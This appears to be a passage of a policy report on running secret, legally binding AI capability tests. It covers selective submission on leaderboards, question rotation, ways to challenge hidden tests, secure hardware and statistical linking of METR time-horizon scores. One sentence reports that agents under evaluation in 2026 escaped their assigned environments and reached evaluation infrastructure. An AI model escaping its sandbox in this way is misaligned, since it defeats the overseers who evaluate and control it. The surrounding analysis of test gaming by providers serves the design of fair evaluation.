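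A provider can benefit from chance without any tuning by testing several versions and using the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and providers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

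The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena ran the ranking and most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

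Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap. They do, but a provider that may choose which score to publish can exploit this kind of random difference. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending the ranking, distinguishes picking a version that is truly better, which is legitimate, from picking a lucky score. The effect of luck on a Chatbot Arena score fades as users cast new votes, but it remains in a score on a fixed set of questions.

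The effect on a legal test can be large. Suppose the pass mark is 75% on 500 questions and a provider's versions all have a true score of 72%. Each version has about a 7% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 19% with three versions and 85% with 27. The real figures would be lower, because versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions. On a trigger test, the provider would pick a version that scored low by chance.

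### Rules for a regulator

A limit on submissions deals with both tuning and lucky versions. Singh and colleagues propose that a provider test at most three private versions at once and that the organiser publish every score. For a legal test, a limit of three submissions per model over the life of a test version would be stricter and easier to enforce. Withdrawn submissions should count, and the limit should apply to a whole corporate group, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, even under the Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A public practice set would let developers find ordinary faults without using up a submission.

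The provider should also say in advance which version it intends to release. The Arena ranking's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already requires written confirmation of this for models in public early release. Arena still allows several private versions, but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough users have voted after its release. A regulator could similarly retest the released model on questions that the provider's earlier versions had not been tested on.

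Rotation supplies those questions. The regulator should write one large pool and split it at random, rather than write a new set each time. A pool of 5,000 questions could provide ten sets of 500. Recht and colleagues found it very hard to match the difficulty of an original test set years later, and point out that a random split, with one part hidden for several years, would have avoided the problem.

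The formula can also set a retirement date, measured in uses. Solved for k, it becomes

k = 0.025 × exp(2ε²n).

If the regulator tolerates an error of 8 points, a set of 500 questions lasts for 15 submissions, enough for five providers to submit three times each. A set of 1,000 questions lasts for about 9,000 submissions. These figures assume that a provider is told only "below" until it passes, and that providers don't learn from each other's results. So if information about the test leaked only through scores, one large set would last far longer than many small ones.

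Small sets are useful because questions can also leak directly. Singh and colleagues note that providers who served their models to Chatbot Arena through their own systems could collect every prompt those models received. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and doesn't represent the live ranking. But a legal test would probably be a fixed set too, which makes the result more relevant to a regulator. A regulator that sends its questions to a provider's servers should treat the set as exposed after one run, unless it can reliably stop the provider from keeping them, for example with secure hardware. Private tests also saturate, so a set may need replacing before it reaches its limit.

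The regulator should keep part of the original random split as a reserve and open it only for disputes. If a model scores around 70% on two sets of 500 questions, a gap of more than about 5.7 points between the two scores would be good evidence that the first was inflated or depressed. A smaller gap would leave the dispute open unless the reserve were larger. Opening the reserve should count towards the provider's limit, because otherwise a provider that had just failed could use a dispute to get another attempt. The opened questions should then join the ordinary rotation, and unused questions from the pool should replace them.

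## How can a result be challenged when the test is secret?

A provider that fails a hidden test may have a weak model, or the test may have marked correct answers wrong. Suppose a clearance test has 500 hidden questions and a pass mark of 75%. A model that gets 370 right scores 74% and fails by five questions. If the answer key is wrong on ten questions, and the model answered at least five of those correctly, it should have passed. The provider has lost access to a market because of the regulator's mistake. It can't prove this without seeing the questions. But if the regulator reveals them, the provider can train on them, and the set is useless for later tests.

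Such mistakes are common enough to matter. OpenAI's audits of two coding tests found many tasks that rejected correct work, but those audits were possible because the tasks were public. Errors also occur in FrontierMath, which is mostly hidden. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected set, so an outsider who doubted a score could inspect very little of the test.

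A provider can find some errors in how the tester ran the model, even without seeing the questions. It needs a record of the model version, settings, tools, output limit, crashes and marking rules. Such a record would have exposed the output-limit fault that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's score in the trial of 33 models. The record should not list which questions the model got wrong, because for a 500-question test that list reveals up to 500 bits of information, compared with about 9 for an exact score.

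### A secret test before the US Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979) concerned an aptitude test that a power company used to choose instrument technicians. According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, ten employees at one plant applied for six such jobs in 1971. None reached the required score, and the company filled the jobs with people from outside their bargaining unit. Their union claimed that the test was unfair and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each employee's score.

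The company gave the union sample questions, scoring details, its studies of the test's validity and a list of scores without names. It refused to hand over the actual questions but offered to show them to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union declined. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, then ordered the company to give the questions directly to the union. The union could not copy them or show them to employees who might take the test, and it had to return them after the dispute.

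The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Board had abused its discretion. The majority saw two weaknesses in the Board's conditions. A court might be unable to punish the union for ignoring them, because the union had not been a party to the court case that enforced the order. And no penalty would deal with an accidental leak, which the majority considered the most realistic danger. The dissenting judges replied that the union had good reasons to be careful, since a leak would damage its relationship with the employer and hurt members who could pass fairly. They also objected that the cost of a psychologist might discourage unions from asking at all.

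The majority's concern applies even more strongly to an AI provider than to the union, which represented people who might take the test again. The provider's own model will take it again, and its engineers could use the questions the same day. The dissenters' point about cost is weaker here, because a company that trains frontier models can afford an expert.

The case still does not settle how much a challenger must be allowed to see. The company had failed to argue before the Board that the questions were irrelevant to the union's work, so the Court considered only how the company should disclose them. In the order that followed, *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce direct delivery to the union. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, the company's lawyer conceded that a psychologist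 chosen by the union should see a "very suspect" test, although general disclosure would ruin it. On that view, access depends on how much evidence there is that something is wrong.

The employees also partly succeeded without anyone on their side seeing the questions. An arbitrator studied the company's statistics and decided that the pass mark of 10.3 was too high, because it excluded people who would probably have done the job well. He ordered the company to let applicants with scores between 9.3 and 10.3 show that they had other qualifications. Three people were in that range, and one got a promotion. So a challenger can contest a threshold using validation data alone, but needs someone to read the questions to find faulty questions.

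### New York's disclosure law

New York took the opposite approach in 1979, after what Education Week (1991) calls intensive lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups. Its law required organisations that run standardised tests to file the questions and answers with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. The filings became public records, and test takers could buy a copy of the questions for a small fee.

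The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), sued to protect its copyright. A trial judge blocked the disclosure law for that test without a full trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed his decision in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991). The judges had to consider whether disclosure was "fair use", an exception to copyright that depends largely on how much the use harms the work's value.

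AAMC argued that it could not reuse published questions, but the state's expert thought reuse was entirely conceivable. He cited a study of an English-language test which predicted that the effect of disclosure would shrink to almost nothing as more questions became public. He also described statistical methods for correcting the scores. The appeal judges held that only a trial could settle this disagreement, and that AAMC could be expected to make some accommodation because the law served a good purpose. They sent the case back, and the state could not enforce the law against AAMC in the meantime. The decision did not establish that a state can force the publication of a secret test.

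The expert's argument is much less convincing for AI. It assumes that few students can memorize thousands of published questions, but a developer can train a model on all of them. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that training on close copies can raise scores on questions the model has never seen.

Judge Mahoney's separate opinion is more useful to an AI regulator. He thought New York could make an exam's author give up a limited part of its copyright in return for permission to hold the exam in the state. A regulator could similarly refuse to use a private company's test unless the contract allows independent inspection and eventual publication.

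New York ended up with partial disclosure. In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York noted that several testing bodies had held fewer exams in the state during the 1980s because they lost a set of questions with each one. The judge issued a temporary order that required the College Board to publish up to four SAT papers a year and let it keep any others secret, provided it warned students who registered for them.

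The current statute, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* page, also sets quotas for disclosure. For the MCAT, it requires the organisation to disclose only one set of questions every four years. This lets the public judge the general quality of the exam, but a student who failed will probably have taken a different set. For tests under the main disclosure rule, the organisation must also keep a file of complaints about questions and scoring, and its replies, which anyone may ask to see. A similar file would suit an AI test, although the regulator would have to withhold complaints that quoted live questions.

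### What an EU provider could see

The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, mainly protects companies from the people who inspect them. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the passage on confidentiality in the Act's preamble, covers information that authorities obtain in their work and protects interests that include trade secrets and the effective implementation of the Act. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a broader pattern: the more sensitive the information, the fewer people see it.

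This rule does not clearly cover questions that the Commission writes itself, because the Commission has not obtained them from anybody. The reference to effective implementation probably gives it a reason to keep them secret anyway. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may claim basic functions of their systems as trade secrets, and a regulator could also keep too much secret by hiding its marking rules along with its questions.

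The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when the AI Office may evaluate a model. If a provider's documents are insufficient, the Office may test the model to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also test a model already in the top category to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The article does not mention testing a model to decide whether it belongs in the top category, though checking whether a provider complied with its duty to notify might amount to the same thing.

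The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules. If the Commission plans to fine a provider, it must first send its preliminary findings. The provider can then ask for access to the file, and gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts engaged by the provider can see the documents in full, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. They may not share the contents with the provider or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. This arrangement is close to the compromise that Detroit Edison offered.

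However, even this limited access may not cover hidden questions. It excludes the internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel, and questions written by Commission staff could count as internal. The regulation does let the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A provider would have a strong argument that it cannot defend itself against a score if nobody on its side can examine the test, but no court has yet ruled on this.

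When a contractor supplies the test questions, the Commission can ask it to identify its business secrets and explain why they are secret. If the contractor doesn't reply, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential, and a whole test set could lose protection.

The provider may also have only 21 days to respond, the minimum the Commission must allow, and its response can have no more than 50 pages, apart from annexes of evidence. It can request an extension, and would probably need one to audit a test. These rules cover only proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider that disputes its classification must rely on the general right of access in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows for confidentiality but sets no procedure.

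Rivals and journalists could try freedom-of-information law instead. EU Regulation 1049/2001 lets institutions withhold a document if disclosure would undermine inspections, investigations or audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. New York's Public Officers Law has a narrower exemption for exam questions requested before their final use. The New York wording is a better model for capability tests because secrecy ends when the regulator retires the questions.

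### Who already has the questions?

A test that is secret from the public can still be known to many people, including the regulator's staff and the outside specialists who write and check the questions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety team has 38 people, so the EU will probably need many such specialists.

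A funder may have the questions too, as the FrontierMath dispute of early 2025 showed. OpenAI had reported a record score on the test for its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's role without OpenAI's permission, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement.

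OpenAI had promised not to train on the FrontierMath material, but the agreement was only verbal, according to Epoch AI's statement in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI denied that the data had guided the development of o1 or o3. There is no public evidence that it broke its promise, but outsiders could not check. Rivals needed OpenAI's written permission to inspect the commissioned problems, so one competitor controlled access to a test that others also took.

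The holdout was a partial remedy. OpenAI would receive the 50 holdout problems without their solutions, which is weaker protection than withholding the problems too, because a company can pay mathematicians to solve them. The holdout is also a small sample. If a model scores about 25% on the other 250 problems, its holdout score must be about 13 points lower for the gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

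The regulator should own the questions in a test with legal force, and no single provider should fund them. A levy on all providers would be safer, paid to the regulator and giving providers no right to see the questions.

The company being tested can also collect the questions during the test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* summarises a case against the owner of a test-preparation company, who had sat the MCAT eight times, over 879 questions in his practice material. A model provider can collect questions more easily, because every prompt arrives on its own servers.

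The Commission can order a provider to turn off logging during an evaluation, but it can't easily confirm that the provider's computers have kept nothing. It can also demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on its own machines. That would keep the questions away from the provider, but the Commission would then have to protect one of the provider's most valuable secrets. A newer risk appeared in 2026, when some agents under test got out of their assigned environments and reached infrastructure used for evaluations.

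### Public practice questions

A regulator can publish some questions and hide the rest. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots. Providers can use the public practice prompts to find formatting problems and check whether the marking is sensible before an official run.

Practice questions can also support a challenge if the regulator randomly divides one pool into practice and hidden questions. Suppose an audit finds 15 faulty questions among 500 practice questions, or 3%. Around 3% of 500 hidden questions are probably faulty too, give or take 2 percentage points. A provider that failed by one point would have good grounds for an inspection, while one that failed by ten would not. The audit can't show which hidden questions are faulty, or whether the provider's model lost marks on them.

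Publishing questions has a serious drawback, because training on a large practice set could also raise a model's score on the hidden questions. The regulator should publish enough questions for a useful audit, and keep some hidden questions in a different format from the published ones to check whether such training has inflated the score.

### Retired questions

Once a regulator has finished using a set of test questions, it can publish the whole set, with the answers and the marking software. Anybody can then look for mistakes, including rivals and academics who have no connection with the dispute. This is the strongest check on the regulator, but it comes after the decision. A provider that was wrongly kept off the market for a year will have lost that year's sales whatever the audit finds.

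The public also needs to know that the published questions are the ones the regulator used. The regulator can prove this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test files before the first run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the questions. When the regulator releases the files, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This would reveal a later substitution, but not who had seen the questions while they were secret.

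The main expense of publishing test questions is writing replacements. Publication also helps developers train for later tests of the same type, so the regulator should withhold any questions it plans to reuse.

### Inspection by an independent expert

The best way to find particular mistakes is to let an expert read the hidden questions. The provider sends its complaint, and the expert checks the questions the provider's model got wrong. In the earlier example, checking all 130 with six reviewers each, as in OpenAI's audit, would take 780 reviews, so the regulator should set a budget and let the expert start with a sample.

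The expert should also check some of the answers marked correct. Otherwise the inspection will find mistakes that lowered the score but miss lenient marking that raised it. If a random sample of 60 of these answers contains no mistakes, the expert can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of all the answers marked correct is wrong.

The provider still has to trust the expert's conclusion without seeing the evidence. To check an expert's independence before appointing them, the Commission must consider any contract they had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many specialists have worked for the leading companies, so this may leave few candidates. The regulator has to trust the expert too, because the expert will remember the questions after returning the documents, and an accidental hint to a former colleague could be impossible to trace.

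### A second test on reserve questions

A retest shows whether luck or contaminated questions explain the first result, but it uses up part of the reserve. It is a poor way to find marking errors. If the regulator split one pool at random into the test and the reserve, and 3% of the pool is faulty, about 3% of the reserve will be faulty too. The model will lose roughly the same number of points again, and the second score will seem to confirm the first. A provider that alleges bad marking therefore needs an expert rather than a retest.

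### Secure hardware

With secure hardware, the provider doesn't see the questions and the regulator doesn't see the weights. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the owner of the computer can't read. An evaluation would work like this:

1. The provider and the regulator agree on the program that will run the test and mark the answers.
2. Each of them encrypts its own material and sends it to the machine.
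3. The chip produces a signed statement that identifies the program in the sealed area. Both sides check the statement before they release their keys.
4. The model answers the questions inside the sealed area, and the program releases only the agreed result.

The signed statement is good evidence that the agreed program ran. If the program also hashes the weights and the questions, both sides can later confirm which files it used. But running a very large model this way requires many chips that all support the method, and staff who can inspect the program. Testing agents is harder still, because a task that needs the open web requires a connection out of the sealed area.

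The hardware can't show that a question is fair or that its answer is right. A faulty question in a sealed test will stay hidden unless the program saves an encrypted log that an independent expert can open. The hash also can't prove that customers get the tested model or that the provider runs it with the same surrounding software. Both sides still depend on the chip's manufacturer, and a design flaw could expose the questions or the model's weights.

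### Handling a dispute

These methods work best in an order that reveals as little as possible at each stage. The regulator should give every provider the record of its own test run. If a provider can point to a specific problem, such as a high fault rate among the practice questions, an expert should inspect the hidden questions. The expert's report to the provider can describe the type of fault and the number of affected questions without quoting them. A judge deciding an appeal should be able to read the questions in private.

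If the expert finds a faulty question, the regulator should remove it for every model that took the test and recalculate all the scores. Removing it only for the provider that complained would give that provider an easier test than its competitors. If a model still scores just below a pass mark, within the test's known margin of error, the regulator would do well to follow the arbitrator's solution in the Detroit Edison dispute and let the provider present other evidence about the model, instead of treating a gap of one or two questions as decisive.

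## How can scores from two versions of a test be compared?

Suppose a law imposes duties on the developer of any model with a 50% time horizon of 5 hours or more on METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old set and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. Under this law, Anthropic would have acquired duties even though the model had not changed.

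Five weeks later, on 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and might have put Opus 4.5 back below the threshold for the duties. A 20% reduction would lower its horizon to 4 hours 16 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted new curves to METR's public data and got 4 hours 54 minutes, just below the threshold. But Zhao's method differs from METR's in some details, and for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it gives 11 hours 4 minutes, compared with METR's corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes. If Zhao's figure for Opus 4.5 is too low by the same proportion, METR's method would give about 5 hours 18 minutes, and the duties would still apply.

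All these figures are well within the margin of error. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and 170 to 729 minutes on the new ones, so neither version could reliably show whether the model was above or below 5 hours. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. Under a law with a fixed threshold, a difference that small can determine which side a model falls on, so a regulator that changes the test also has to work out where the old threshold falls on the new scale.

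### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The two versions have 155 tasks in common, but only 102 of those are unchanged. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a skilled human needs. Such a change can move a model's time horizon even if the model does the same thing on the task.

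METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5's result fell slightly with the new software, from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in their task scores, and both did better with the old software, so the rise for Sonnet 4.5 may be chance. The comparison still matters to regulators because changing the software that runs a test can change the results even when the tasks stay the same.

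The correction in March, by contrast, fixed an error of calculation. For each model, METR fits a curve with two parameters, the horizon and the slope. The slope describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. No single percentage adjustment could correct every model's horizon, but METR could recalculate the horizons from results it already had. A regulator that keeps the raw results can correct such an error in the same way. New tasks are harder to deal with, because the old results don't show how a model would do on them.

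### Putting two versions on one scale

Linking statistically converts scores from one test version to the scale of another. It needs anchors, which are questions that appear in both versions or models tested on both.

Percentages are awkward to convert directly, because a point means different things on an easy test and a hard one. Statisticians therefore usually start from a model that gives each question a difficulty d and each AI model an ability a:

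P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1. A model with ability 3 has chances of 95% and 88% on the same questions. The models differ by 7 points on the easier question and 15 on the harder one, so a regulator can't correct for a harder test by adjusting every model's score by the same number of points.

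This approach belongs to item-response theory, a set of methods for jointly estimating test takers' ability and questions' difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the same number, called the slope, for every model. METR's original method gives each model its own slope, which makes linking harder because one model may be ahead on short tasks and another on long ones, so no single number can rank them for every version of the test. However, METR found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did.

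Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. If a statistician adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because changing the multiplier can compensate for a different unit. Two versions that a regulator analyses separately will therefore have scales with different zero points and units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The regulator can use anchors to convert one scale into the other. If a question hasn't changed, any systematic difference between its two difficulty estimates must come from the scales, as must any systematic difference between the two ability estimates for an unchanged model.

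### A worked conversion

A simple method of linking matches the average and the spread (the standard deviation) of the anchors on the two scales. Let m_old and s_old be the average and spread of the anchor models' abilities on the old scale, and m_new and s_new the same quantities on the new one. An old value x becomes

y = m_new + (s_new / s_old)(x − m_old).

Suppose the anchor models average 2.0 with a spread of 1.0 on the old scale, and 2.6 with a spread of 1.2 on the new one. The old legal threshold was 3.0. On the new scale it becomes

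2.6 + (1.2 / 1.0)(3.0 − 2.0) = 3.8.

If the regulator had left the threshold at 3.0, the duties would have applied to a model that scored 3.5 on the new scale. That score converts to 2.75 on the old scale, so the model should be exempt.

The figure of 3.8 is an estimate, because the anchor models never fall exactly on the line. If their new scores typically miss it by r, and there are n of them, the standard error of the converted threshold is roughly

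r × √[1/n + z²/(n − 1)],

where z is the distance between the old threshold and the anchors' average, measured in spreads. In the example z is 1. With ten anchor models and a typical miss of 0.3, the standard error is 0.14, and the 95% range for the threshold runs from about 3.5 to 4.1. With four anchors it runs from 2.8 to 4.8, partly because four models give such a poor idea of how large the typical miss is.

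In the formula, the error is smallest when the anchors' average is at the threshold, where z is 0. A regulator should therefore prefer anchor models that score a little above or below the threshold to a set that includes very weak ones.

The candidate model's score has its own error, which combines with the conversion error. If the candidate's standard error is 0.2, the total is √(0.14² + 0.2²), or about 0.24. Testing the candidate on more questions reduces its own error but not the conversion error. If the conversion error makes the regulator's new threshold 0.2 too high, it is too high for every provider until someone repeats the linking with better anchors.

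Running the anchor models many times on the same tasks adds little information, because repeated runs mostly give the same result. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at a task had all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. More tasks or more anchor models would add more information.

### Converting the 5-hour threshold

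The same method can convert the hypothetical 5-hour threshold from METR's old tasks to its new ones. METR compares the two results for seven models:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
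| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These figures predate the March correction. Horizons differ by large factors, so it makes sense to calculate with their logarithms. The old threshold of 5 hours becomes 7 hours 48 minutes with all seven models as anchors, and 6 hours 30 minutes with only the five most recent. Also leaving out GPT-5, whose horizon rose far more than the others', lowers it to 5 hours 47 minutes.

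Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, falls below all three converted thresholds. In the opening example it acquired duties only because the legislator kept the number 5 when the scale changed. But the three thresholds differ by up to two hours, and a regulator would have to choose one. The five recent models are probably the better anchors. The line through all seven models predicts 7 hours 26 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, two hours more than METR measured, because the two old GPT-4 models skew it. Even with the five recent models as anchors, the 95% range for the converted threshold is very wide, from about 4 hours to nearly 11.

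The GPT-4 models' horizons may have shifted so much because both lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a human needs, and found that difficulty hardly rises in this range. A small change in a model's measured ability can therefore move its horizon by many minutes. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

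A regulator could avoid this distortion by linking the versions on the ability scale before converting the threshold into hours. The two researchers found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so the ranking of models would barely change. But few people outside the field would know what an ability of 1.7 means, whereas most people can picture five hours of a programmer's work.

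METR thinks the tasks it added probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It calls this a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria, and considers the better tasks worth a slight change in what it measures. Progress since 2023 also looked faster on the new set, with horizons doubling every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old one. This is a reasonable choice for a research organisation, but a regulator has less freedom to redefine what it measures, so it should write the selection criteria before anyone writes the tasks. For example, it could fix the share of tasks of each type and length, and require human timings for the long ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

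### Combining many benchmarks

Linking can also join tests that have no questions in common, if some models have taken more than one of the tests. For example, if one group of models took tests A and B, and another took B and C, a statistician can place all three tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress, uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can cover so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside unit such as human time, but this makes its numbers harder to interpret.

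Scores on a jointly estimated index are never permanently fixed. Adding a benchmark or a model re-estimates every difficulty and every ability, including those of models that have not been retested. The changes may be small, but a model close to a legal threshold could cross it because a different company had released a product. A law that used such an index would have to name a dated edition. Alternatively, the regulator could fix the difficulties of the old questions and estimate only those of the new ones. This would keep old scores unchanged, but it would also preserve any errors in them.

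Repeated linking causes the scale to drift. A regulator that replaced its test every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for their basket of benchmarks, would convert scores ten times in five years. If each conversion has a standard error of 0.14 and the errors are independent, the combined standard error after ten is 0.14 × √10, or about 0.44. In the worked example, this would make the threshold uncertain by almost a whole point in either direction. Errors in the same direction add up faster. The regulator can limit the drift by linking each new version to the original as well as to the previous version, but this requires anchor models that are still available years later.

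### Versions that measure different things

Linking assumes that both versions measure the same ability. The formula gives an answer even when they don't. For example, it would convert a threshold from a chemistry test to a hacking test if some models had taken both, and the result would look as precise as a valid conversion.

Models' time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of task. METR found that their horizons on mathematics were fairly similar to those on software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Suppose a regulator replaced some software tasks with tasks of this kind. Today's models would do worse, and linking would treat the new version as simply harder. If a developer later greatly improved its model's perception of images, its score would rise steeply on the new version and cross the converted threshold, even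 though its skill at software, which the legislator had in mind, had not changed.

Benchmarks meant to measure the same concept are not always interchangeable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks often did not. BBQ is meant to measure bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A regulator that replaced one bias test with another could therefore change the legal standard without noticing.

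Rankings on capability benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed as closely across groups of tests as within them, so a knowledge test ranked models much as a reasoning test did. This agreement may overstate how easily one test could replace another, because the 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and a large model usually beats a small one at almost everything. Models near a legal threshold would be much closer in general ability, so their particular strengths would affect their rankings more. The agreement also depends on developers improving many skills together. If a law regulated one skill through a test of another, a developer could hold back the tested skill and keep improving the regulated one.

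For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden results clearly better, the benchmarks are probably measuring different things. This check suits a regulator well, who could run it on the old and new versions of a test and refuse to link them if a single ability was not enough. But the check needs models whose strengths differ. If every model is equally good at both skills, a single ability will predict the results just as well, and the difference between the benchmarks will appear only when a more specialised model arrives.

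How a benchmark asks and marks its questions can matter as much as the subject. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with similar designs agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. A regulator that replaced multiple-choice questions with written answers marked by another AI model would have to check the link between old and new scores again, even if every question covered the same material.

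A link that holds on today's tasks may also fail on harder ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with human time in the same way beyond METR's 30-hour maximum. They suggest that it could level off again or rise more steeply. Extending the old line to a threshold such as 100 hours would be a guess, even if many anchors supported the line below 30 hours.

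### Anchor questions that have changed or leaked

A shared question is useful only if it is equally difficult in both versions. Corrections often break this condition. When Epoch AI corrected the faulty FrontierMath problems, for example, the old versions became unsuitable as anchors. A problem with a wrong answer in the key looks extremely hard because every correct solution fails, and fixing the key makes it easier. If only the key was wrong, a regulator that had kept the models' answers could mark them again and use the problem as an anchor. If the wording was wrong too, the old models would have to attempt the corrected problem.

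Leaks do more damage because they are harder to notice. Suppose a regulator links two versions through 20 shared questions, and developers have trained on those questions since the first version, making them half a point easier on the ability scale for newer models. The linking procedure relies on the shared questions staying equally hard, so it overestimates the difficulty of the fresh questions by half a point. Every model that does well on the fresh questions then gets too much credit, even if it never trained on the shared ones.

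If only a few anchor questions have leaked, the regulator can identify them because their difficulty has fallen much more than that of the others. It can then drop them and repeat the calculation. This doesn't work if all the anchor questions leaked to the same extent, but the regulator can also check the conversion with anchor models, which take both versions of the test. A model trained before the leak can't have learned the questions, so if it runs without web access, its results still show how hard they are. If the anchor questions and anchor models give clearly different conversions, at least one of the two groups is faulty.

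METR's tasks show how much a few anchors can influence a result. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public. When METR excluded these, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most recent models changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. A leak would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at optimising programs. Whichever explanation is right, tasks like these make poor anchors because they are much easier for one model than for its competitors.

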